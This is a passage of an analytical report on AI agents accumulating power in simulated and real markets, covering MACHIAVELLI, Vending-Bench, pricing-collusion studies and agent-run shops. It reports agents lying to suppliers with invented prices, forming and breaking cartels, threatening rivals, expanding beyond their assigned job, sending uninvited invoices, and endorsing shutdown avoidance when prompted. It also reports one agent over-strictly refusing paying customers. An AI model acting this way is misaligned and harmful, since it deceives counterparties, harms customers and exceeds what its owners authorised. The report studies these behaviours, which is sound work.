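Pan and colleagues came closer to measuring accumulation in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games. The player reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. Labels on the scenes record harm to other characters, thirteen kinds of ethical violation and four kinds of power: physical effects, money, effects on wellbeing, and social influence.

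Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the benchmark on ten of the games. They trained one agent purely for points and tried two ways of restraining it. The first, an "artificial conscience" devised by Pan and colleagues, uses a language model to score actions for immorality, harm and power-seeking, and lowers the estimated value of bad ones during training. The second leaves the trained agent unchanged and combines its preferences with a classifier's each time it chooses an action. In the table, 100 is the score of an agent that chooses at random, and points are a percentage of those available.

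| Agent | Power | Money | Violations | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points | 164 | 151 | 162 | 29.7 |
| With artificial conscience | 106 | 113 | 106 | 27.7 |
| Steered, half weight on classifier | 96 | 91 | 100 | 15.6 |
| Steered, full weight on classifier | 88 | 92 | 95 | 11.9 |

Training for points raised power by about two thirds over random play. The artificial conscience removed 90% of that increase and lowered the score by 7%. Steering at half weight removed all of the increase but lowered the score by 47%. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent restrained during training can learn another route to its points, while steering overrides what the agent has already learned.

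The conscience penalised immorality and harm as well as power, so these figures do not show how many points an agent would lose if only power were penalised. For money, the kind of power closest to the shop's, the reduction from steering was not statistically significant, because the unrestrained agent's results varied so much between games. The games' writers also decided what earns points. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) gives the example of an achievement that requires being very mean to a child. The number of points an agent loses by behaving well in MACHIAVELLI depends on such choices, and the loss from behaving well in a market would be different.

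### Lawful gains in the labels

In principle, MACHIAVELLI's labels can distinguish the hardware shop's purchase from the theft, because both would count as economic power but only the theft would also be labelled as stealing. A researcher could add up the power an agent gains in scenes with no violation and use the total as a rough measure of lawful accumulation. The power scores above combine all gains, however the agent made them.

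Even that measure would follow morality more closely than law. White lies, emotional bullying and eavesdropping count as violations, though many instances are legal. Of the two labels closest to law, one covers broken promises and contracts, and the other is a catch-all for wrongdoing that includes breaking laws. Mujtaba and colleagues left both out of their analysis because they were among the rarest.

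They also found that power in these games tends to go together with killing, physical harm and stealing. An agent steered away from power may therefore score lower mostly because it fights and steals less, so a lower score is weak evidence of how it would treat an honest business opportunity.

Some evidence suggests that the labels for acquiring power capture more than general wrongdoing. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model that judges which of two actions is worse. Asking it specifically about acquisition, instead of wrongdoing in general, improved its ranking by 0.095 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement for harm was only 0.027. But the labels can be strange. In one pair, finding a quiet spot for a nap is labelled more power-seeking than pretending to be a rich guest who is already on the list.

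The larger problem is that the labels record what an action does in its scene, while power in the AUP sense is what the agent could do afterwards. The economic label covers the "economic impact" of the player's actions, so giving away a fortune might count, as making one would, but an unused option to buy a building might not.

### Discouraging power in language models

Most agents that run businesses today are language models, which are very different from agents that learned a single game from scratch. MACHIAVELLI's results for language models are weak evidence because Mujtaba and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It scored 101 for power, about the same as random play, so there was hardly any accumulation to restrain. Prompting it to be good, and not greedy or power-hungry, lowered the score to 99.

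Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, came closer to discouraging lawful gains. They trained three small open models to give low ratings to survey statements about power, which mostly described legitimate influence, wealth and recognition. The models then played MACHIAVELLI. Compared with versions trained on unchanged ratings, one model's power score did not change, another's rose by 5.45 and the third's fell by 1.69. Training the models to say they cared less about wealth and influence did not reliably make them gain less power. However, Nie and colleagues note that the surveys and the game labels define power differently, which may explain part of the result.

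A direct instruction had a much larger effect in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026). When a sentence or two in the prompt encouraged a model to protect its ability to act, 82% of its answers to a set of scenarios proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself, compared with 3% when the prompt forbade such behaviour. The study had no neutral prompt, so it doesn't show how the model would behave by default. Its scenarios also concern evasion and deception more than trade.

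Penalties in training can also change how language models act. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents trained on system administration and customer service with a penalty for breaking rules, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. Violations fell almost to zero while success at the tasks stayed high. A program can check whether an agent broke a rule like that, but it is much harder to check whether a purchase made an agent too powerful.

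*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, so the penalty no longer measures power.

Other researchers measure power-seeking without penalising it, usually in ways that exclude lawful gains. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that experimenters often measure it as escaping human control or winning by illegitimate means, such as altering the board in a chess game. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put models in charge of a simulated computer system and estimated that they sought power in between 0 and about 5% of cases, depending on the model. These results are reassuring about unprompted power grabs, but Azarm and Wei counted only behaviour that went beyond what the task required, and an agent told to raise profits can argue that its task requires buying a rival.

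### Markets without a charge on power

The grid worlds and SafeLife contain no market. MACHIAVELLI's characters can gain money, but only through choices an author wrote in advance, so an agent can't look for a cheaper supplier or decide how much of its earnings to reinvest.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 place language models in economic settings. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces one of them, EconSafeBench, in which agents place trades, set prices and wages, and allocate resources. An agent counts as safe if it pursues its objective without violating rules on matters such as regulation, fairness and the use of data. By that standard, an agent can buy one rival or fifty and still be safe, as long as no rule forbids the purchases.

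*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models compete for votes on a simulated social network by choosing which joke images to post and where. When survival depended on hitting a target, the models chose harmful images 15 percentage points more often on average. Moderators sometimes removed these images, but the models kept choosing them at a high rate. This is a warning for anyone relying on sanctions to control agents in a market. The experiment doesn't test a penalty on power, because the moderators penalised harmful content rather than success.

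None of these experiments penalises an agent for gaining power in a market where it can buy, sell and reinvest. The most direct test would be to give two groups of agents the same trading task and penalise only one group for gaining power.

In one possible experiment, each agent runs a simulated hardware shop for five years. It can order stock, set prices, borrow, sign contracts and buy other shops. Two groups of agents start with the same model, cash and rivals, but one trains on profit alone and the other on profit minus λ times the agent's gain in power. A third group could train on profit minus a penalty of similar size that is unrelated to power, to show whether any difference comes from penalising power or simply from earning less reward.

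Researchers can measure power more easily in a simulation because they can copy it. After a purchase, they could give the shop to a fresh agent with a different goal, such as fitting kitchens, and compare its results with those from a copy in which the original agent had waited instead of buying. This takes a lot of computation. With three goals and ten runs per goal from each of the two positions, measuring one decision takes 60 runs and measuring a thousand takes 60,000.

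A less demanding option is to estimate empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate it from text records of an agent's behaviour. Under certain assumptions, empowerment also sets a lower limit on the agent's average reward across many goals, so it is close to what AUP's designers mean by power. However, Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the available actions are described. For example, splitting "order paint" into a separate action for each of twelve colours might raise the estimate without giving the shop any more power.

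The researchers could use profit to measure what the charge costs and final holdings to see whether it works. They should also have the owner try to replace the agent, cancel its contracts and sell a branch, since a smaller shop is not necessarily easier to correct. They would need to count the holdings of any subsidiaries, because an agent could avoid the charge by growing through them.

The agents should also have opportunities to steal, with a realistic chance of getting caught. If property keeps agents lawful by giving them something to lose, the charged group should steal more often because it is poorer. If wealth mainly helps agents escape punishment, the uncharged group should steal more as it grows richer. Either result would help settle a disagreement that so far rests on invented numbers.

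Existing simulations, such as Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a vending machine business for profit, could serve as the condition without an impact penalty in this experiment.

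## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

Vending-Bench scores models only on money, regardless of how they earn it. Some models earned a lot by ordinary trade, while others also fixed prices and lied to suppliers. In separate pricing experiments, AI agents sometimes kept prices high without making any agreement, and competition law may not prohibit this.

### One machine, $500 and a year

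Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the benchmark. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day to keep in place, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

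A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has to deal with people who don't act in its interests. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers write in demanding refunds. An agent that is too trusting can lose money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, paid a supplier that turned out to have closed down.

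The Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own balance. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents in a round that Andon Labs ran in July 2026 knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models, because each used a human name.

### The scores in September 2026

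GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, led the single-player rankings in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. The table compares its result with those of four other models, using the scores and descriptions of conduct in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
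| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers |

The balances come from solo runs with no rivals, so Opus 5's $11,182 can't be a result of the cartels. In the September Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

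Astra, the most profitable model, was also the honest one. Earlier results had suggested that good conduct might reduce profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the Anthropic model formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of deception, but also made less money. Astra's result is a single counterexample, but it shows that a model can do very well at this task without lying. Andon Labs attributes high scores mainly to working steadily through the whole year and finding good prices, either by negotiating hard or by switching to a better supplier.

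Small gaps between models' balances mean little. Opus 5 leads the older Opus 4.7 by about $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for the two scores. The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### What the balance rewards

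Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, and unrealised profits do not. Saving a dollar by ignoring a customer who is owed a refund therefore adds as much to the score as saving a dollar by finding a cheaper wholesaler. Misconduct lowers the score only if the agent loses business because of it later in the year.

This scoring also limits accumulation in a way that a real market would not. Suppose a second machine costs $3,000 and earns $15 a day after expenses. It takes 200 days to pay for itself, so an agent maximising its final balance should buy it before day 165 or not at all. A real owner might still buy it on day 200, because it would keep earning for years. The agent should also let its stock run down near the end of the year, since unsold drinks add nothing to the balance.

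Vending-Bench measures money well but power rather badly, because influence counts only if the agent turns it into cash before the simulation ends. If a rival depends on the agent for supplies on the last day, that dependence adds nothing to the score, although in a real business it might be the most valuable thing the agent had gained. With only one machine to fill, the agent also has little to spend money on, so it probably had no further use for most of the $15,515.

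### Growth by ordinary trade

Every profitable run includes some lawful accumulation. The agent buys stock, sells it for more than it cost, keeps part of the proceeds and spends the rest on more stock. Nobody has reason to object to this, and it accounts for most of what successful models do.

Selling to rivals is lawful too. Futurism reports that in an earlier Arena round, Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Both the hard bargaining and the lie helped the agent get ahead.

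A wholesale business can also give an agent power over its customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. The model's notes describe "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Supplying a competitor is legal, and being its only supplier usually is too. But Fable 5 wanted the dependence so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and dictating them could well be illegal.

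This is the clearest example in Vending-Bench of an agent seeking influence as a means to profit, as instrumental convergence would predict.

### Growth beyond the assignment

In July, Opus 5 set up as a wholesaler without being asked, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Inc. Russia reports that it also planned to install a second vending machine, although its job was to run one.

A second machine harms nobody, and an owner who wanted more profit might welcome it. Of all this conduct, the plan most resembles the hardware shop's purchase of its rival. Whether it is lawful accumulation depends on what the owner had authorised, because an agent that spends its employer's money without authority may be breaking its terms of appointment. The instructions are ambiguous about that authority. They give the agent one machine to manage, but also make profit its primary goal and tell it to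 rely on its own capabilities.

A human manager would probably ask the owner, but the simulated owner offers no help, so the agent had nobody to ask for permission. The report describes a plan but no purchase, and one plan in one simulated business is weak evidence of a general tendency to expand. It does show that a model can treat the limits of its job as negotiable when growth would raise its score.

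### Price-fixing and broken promises

The July round included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol began by proposing that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

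*Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 at first refused to collude on ethical grounds but later gave in. At one point it proposed that the agents divide the market by product type instead of fixing prices, reasoning that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from dividing a market as well as from fixing prices, so the model had only proposed a different offence.

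The agent also offered bulk discounts to rivals that kept to the retail prices it wanted. Inc. Russia reports that the agent also threatened a price war against those who refused. The pricing condition turns a lawful wholesale discount into a practice very close to price-fixing, because the agent and the rivals it supplied were selling drinks on the same street.

Opus 5 was also an unreliable partner. It promised Kimi K3 that a pact would last all year, broke the pact 12 days later and admitted this a week after that. During that week, both of Kimi K3's competitors charged low prices. Over the whole round, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

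Customers may have benefited when these pacts collapsed, because prices fell. But in a real market, the broken promises would not count in the agents' favour. Courts do not enforce cartel agreements, and an agent that breaks one to win sales has only gone back to competing after lying about it.

### From cartels in July to lies in September

None of the three newer models that Andon Labs tested in September colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three deceived suppliers, however.

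Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Opus 5.5 met this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. It also wrote that the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

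In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It asked its supplier for $1.00 and was refused, then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false figure, which saved the agent 35 cents per soda. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, and shortly afterwards told another supplier that it was already getting $2.45.

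Hard bargainers often bluff about how much they are willing to pay, but inventing a competitor's price is a false statement of fact. In many legal systems, a supplier that agreed to a contract because of such a statement could cancel the contract or claim damages. But the supplier would first have to find out that the price was invented, and few would ask a competitor what it had charged.

The change in cartel behaviour from July to September is encouraging but hard to explain, because different models took part, in different combinations, and an agent can't form a cartel if its rivals refuse. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 specifically not to collude, in which case the training did not extend to lies about prices. OpenAI's models, by contrast, became less honest with suppliers. GPT-5.5 cited accurate prices to them, but GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has caught lying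 to them.

The models' conduct has not improved steadily over time. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped by May, but Fable 5 used them again in June. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs. Anyone who has one of these models run a business can't assume that a new version will behave like the one it replaces.

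### Agents that know it is a simulation

The models in the July round knew that they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks this does not excuse them. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

The objection still has some merit. A person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and a model that believes its suppliers don't exist may see no harm in lying to them. The instructions also resemble the rules of a game, with a year to play and a single number to maximise. If the objection is right, Vending-Bench makes models look worse than they would be in a real shop.

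But knowing about the test could also make the models look better, because a model that suspects someone will read its emails has a reason to behave well. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals to collude might partly reflect that suspicion. Since awareness could make conduct better or worse, one cannot correct for it by assuming that a real business would see half as many lies, or twice as many.

The simulation does establish that the models can work out how to make a rival dependent on them, and can produce a convincing set of false prices when this is to their advantage. It took little to bring out this behaviour, since nobody told the models to lie or collude. Andon Labs itself regards the results as observations, not as a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

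Other tests can give a different impression of the same model. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's release materials for Opus 5 reported the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings may be correct. Anthropic's figure comes from standard audits, while Vending-Bench rewards a model for months of bargaining with parties who may be trying to cheat it. (Andon Labs also runs real shops, where the customers and losses are not simulated.)

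### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Vending-Bench is too complicated for anyone to calculate what prices its agents ought to charge. Economists use simpler markets, in which they can compare an agent's price with two benchmarks: the competitive price, at which no seller could raise its own profit by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit.

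*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), sets out a model of two sellers with the same costs. Each one's sales fall when it raises its own price and rise when the other seller does:

sales = a − b × own price + d × rival's price

Suppose two machines sell cans of drink that cost the sellers $1 each, with a = 100, b = 60 and d = 40. The competitive price is then $2 and the monopoly price is $3. The table shows what one seller earns per day if each seller must choose between these two prices.

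| | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge $3 | $80 | $0 |
| Charge $2 | $100 | $60 |

On any single day, charging $2 is better whatever the rival does, so both would do so and earn $60. If they meet every day, a seller can hold its price at $3 for as long as the other does, and return to $2 forever after the first cut. If δ is again the weight on the next round, here the next day, then:

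value of staying at $3 = 80 / (1 − δ)

value of undercutting = 100 + 60δ / (1 − δ)

Staying at $3 is worth more than undercutting whenever δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9, for example, it is worth $800, compared with $640. Sellers therefore keep prices high only if they are patient enough to care about the price war that a cut would start. In the Arena this threat weakens towards the end of the year, when little time is left for a price war.

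### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can reach the $3 price without discussing it. Each sees that the other has not cut its price, expects a cut to start a price war, and keeps its own price where it is. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) points out that competition law targets agreements, so it may not reach sellers who have made none. The Arena's price pacts, by comparison, were ordinary cartels, with emails that an investigator could read.

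Customers lose the same amount either way. In the example, raising the price from $2 to $3 cuts sales from 120 cans a day to 80. Buyers pay an extra $80 for the cans still sold, and people who stop buying lose about $20 worth of enjoyment. The sellers gain only $40 between them, so the losses exceed the gains by about $60. The usual defence of effects that run through prices does not apply, because these sellers are large enough to set the price.

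This gain is lawful but harmful. A penalty like AUP could discourage it where competition law does not, but the penalty would be just as heavy if a seller had earned the same profit by offering better drinks.

### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues ran repeated pricing games with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Each period, an agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that linked them. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them in the prompt how far ahead to maximise profit. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price, while two patient ones settled about 22% above it. The patient agents gave avoiding a destructive price war as one reason for their choices.

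Prices fell gradually as patient agents were added, from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. If the competitive price of a drink were $2 in each case, customers would pay $2.72 with three sellers, $2.22 with four and $2.06 with five.

These results make buying a rival look less harmless. Suppose five shops become three through two friendly takeovers. The owners who sell are content, nobody breaks a promise, and the buyers may be too small for a competition authority to notice. If the shops' agents behaved like the ones in this experiment, customers might still pay about a third more, without anyone having agreed on a price. The comparison is rough, because Keppo and colleagues ran separate games with different numbers of sellers and did not study mergers. The jump in prices from two sellers to three is also hard to reconcile with a simple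 rule that more competitors mean lower prices.

Differences between the sellers mattered as well:

- **Patience:** one patient and one short-sighted agent kept prices 10% above the competitive level.
- **Information:** prices were 7% above it when one agent could see less data about its competitor than the other could.
- **Type of algorithm:** against a simpler trial-and-error learner, a language model kept prices only 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the learner went on adapting.
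- **Size of model:** a larger and a smaller version of the same kind of model reached 21%, almost as much as two equal ones, with the larger leading and the smaller following.

A market where every shop runs a copy of the same patient model could be worse for customers than one with the same number of shops running different software. A gap in ability alone does not protect customers.

### Punishing a price cut

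A high price may result from collusion, or an agent may have misjudged its market. In the second case, a rival could undercut the agent without starting a price war. Tran and Yu devised a test that distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers pause a running market and copy it. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single period, say by 10%, and then let both versions continue. Because both use the same random draws, any difference between them in what the rival does next is a response to the cut. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the cut in full and scores 1.

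Even an agent that maximises only today's profit can be expected to lower its price a little when a rival does, because the rival's cut makes a slightly lower price more profitable. In Tran and Yu's game, such a seller lowers its price by between 0.29 and 0.44 of the rival's cut. In the drinks example, it would lower its price by a third of the cut. A response is evidence that someone is enforcing high prices only if it is larger than this and leaves the seller who cut its price first no better off.

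Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Several other models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Tran and Yu measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 1.86. When they multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should make no difference, its score fell to 0.98. The model seems to have favoured certain numbers, and it hardly reacted when its rival cut prices.

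Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model against two kinds of opponent. Copies whose opponent repeated their last price learned to charge roughly the monopoly price but never to respond to a cut. Copies whose opponent kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts, and in four runs out of nine this made undercutting unprofitable. The two kinds of agent looked identical until someone cut a price, and they made the same profits when playing against themselves.

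Keppo and colleagues argue that this matters less, because the price is what hurts customers and regulators can't observe executives' intentions either. They are right about the harm on any given day, but the two situations call for different remedies. If sellers don't punish price cuts, a newcomer that charges less will win customers and the price should fall. But the threat of retaliation may keep newcomers out, and a regulator would then have to act against the retaliation itself.

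### Monitoring, warnings and penalties

Agents can complain to the Arena's management, but it never intervenes. Every complaint received the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly reported Opus 5's conditional discounts, and Opus 5 kept colluding. Since no report led to a penalty, this is little evidence of how the agents would respond to a regulator that penalised violations. GPT-5.6 Sol also demanded a fine after breaking its own pact, which suggests that agents would use a complaints system against competitors, so a real regulator would have to sort honest complaints from tactical ones.

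Instructions can change an agent's behaviour without any penalty. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their work with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and found that explicit prompts to avoid collusion affected its pricing. Such prompts are an easy safeguard for an owner who wants to obey the law, but an owner who prefers the higher prices can leave them out.

Agents can also learn from penalties they meet in training. Tran and Yu's copies learned to keep their prices high against an opponent that answered every cut with one of its own. This is deterrence, though here it served to keep prices high. But the agents never discovered that a costly price war would stop an opponent from cheating, because they hardly ever tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the agents learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those where they had been forced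 to.

A fine for price-fixing might have the same limited effect. An agent fined for emailing rivals about prices could learn to stop emailing them and still keep its prices high. A regulator would then have less evidence, and customers would pay just as much.

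## Evidence from real businesses run by AI agents and by people

AI agents now run businesses with real customers, and most of the documented businesses have lost money. None has grown rich enough for anyone to observe what an AI agent does with wealth. Companies run by people have a much longer history of lawful accumulation, and in some cases their money seems to have bought political influence or lighter treatment from prosecutors.

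### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, moved to real markets with MMM-Bench, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a round that began on November 30, 2026. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email, and the models could launch other agents to help them. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

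All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A business that never opened would have ranked above it, so the ranking rewards caution at least as much as skill.

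Fable was the only model that sold steadily, but it also ran the worst performer of the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. That business printed same-day funeral programmes and lost $503. Its two orders brought in $338, so it must have spent about $841 of its $1,000.

Even so, Fable would have come close to breaking even if as many of its clicks had led to sales as is typical. All twelve sales in the round came through search adverts, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. This estimate leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. Three days is also very little time for a new business to become profitable.

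### From an office fridge to a shop

Agents have run some physical shops for much longer. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and the shop lost money.

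Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also decided to expand the business to New York and London because staff in those offices wanted machines too, so this growth only resembles the expansion that instrumental convergence predicts. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

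The agent nearly broke the law twice, apparently without meaning to. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, even though a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and it offered a staff member security work at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed down when colleagues pointed out the problems. An agent that runs a business alone would need to know such rules itself.

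Customers could also talk these agents into losing money. Futurism reports that a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after its agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The newspaper's reporters had persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs began a larger experiment, Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs separately paid roughly $20,000 to run the AI. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot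 a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives a larger loss, $62,000 after four months. The two accounts would roughly agree if the larger figure includes the AI bill.

Some of the losses have obvious causes. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. One employee told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", Slashdot reports. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

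The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has done no better. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

### Who owns the money

Andon Labs legally owns Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner. Andon Labs supplied the money and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which is far more than Luna's whole budget. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employs the shop's workers. Luna directs the money, but Andon Labs reviews Luna's messages and could take the account away.

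None of these businesses paid for its own AI out of its earnings. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows how far some agents are from doing so. Seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Running them cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. An average agent that had to pay its running costs from its $300 would have run out of money after about 54 hours, even if it had bought nothing else.

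A few agents have received or earned much larger sums. TechCrunch reported that in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Strangers later sent it cryptocurrency tokens that were at one point worth more than $1 million. These were gifts, mostly from people speculating on the tokens, and the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the digital wallet that held them. eBiz Facts' *New business ideas*, a business-tips newsletter, credits the agent Felix with making $177,000. Such newsletters favour success stories, and Felix's creator planned to review its first product, so this is weak evidence of what an agent can earn alone.

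The law may soon give such agents a more formal position. Delaware is considering a type of company, the AIC, that an AI agent would manage (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). It would have much the same legal powers as the A-corp. The state would supervise it as part of a trial (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*).

### Bills for work nobody ordered

The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment earned nothing from customers, but two of them sent strangers bills totalling $12,431. An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which offered to check people's software for faults, billed most of this. When email providers blocked its messages, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe would email those for it. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each. The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that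 it was "a legitimate sales action".

Bottleneck Labs cancelled every invoice. If even one recipient had paid the $599, the agent would have almost tripled its starting money and finished well ahead of the other six. As in Vending-Bench, a ranking by profit would have counted that payment the same as an honest sale.

An agent based on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of people looking for work and emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs. One person complained publicly of getting about three such emails a day. US law allows some unsolicited commercial email, but a sender has to stop when the recipient asks. The agent's conduct may therefore have been lawful at first and become unlawful later, which makes it hard to cleanly separate lawful from unlawful earnings.

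In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had a working phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. It spent $99.50 hiring people to test the app and gave them an incentive to buy it. Their purchases would have made the app look more successful while enriching only the testing service. The agent ended the day with $250.50 and no new revenue.

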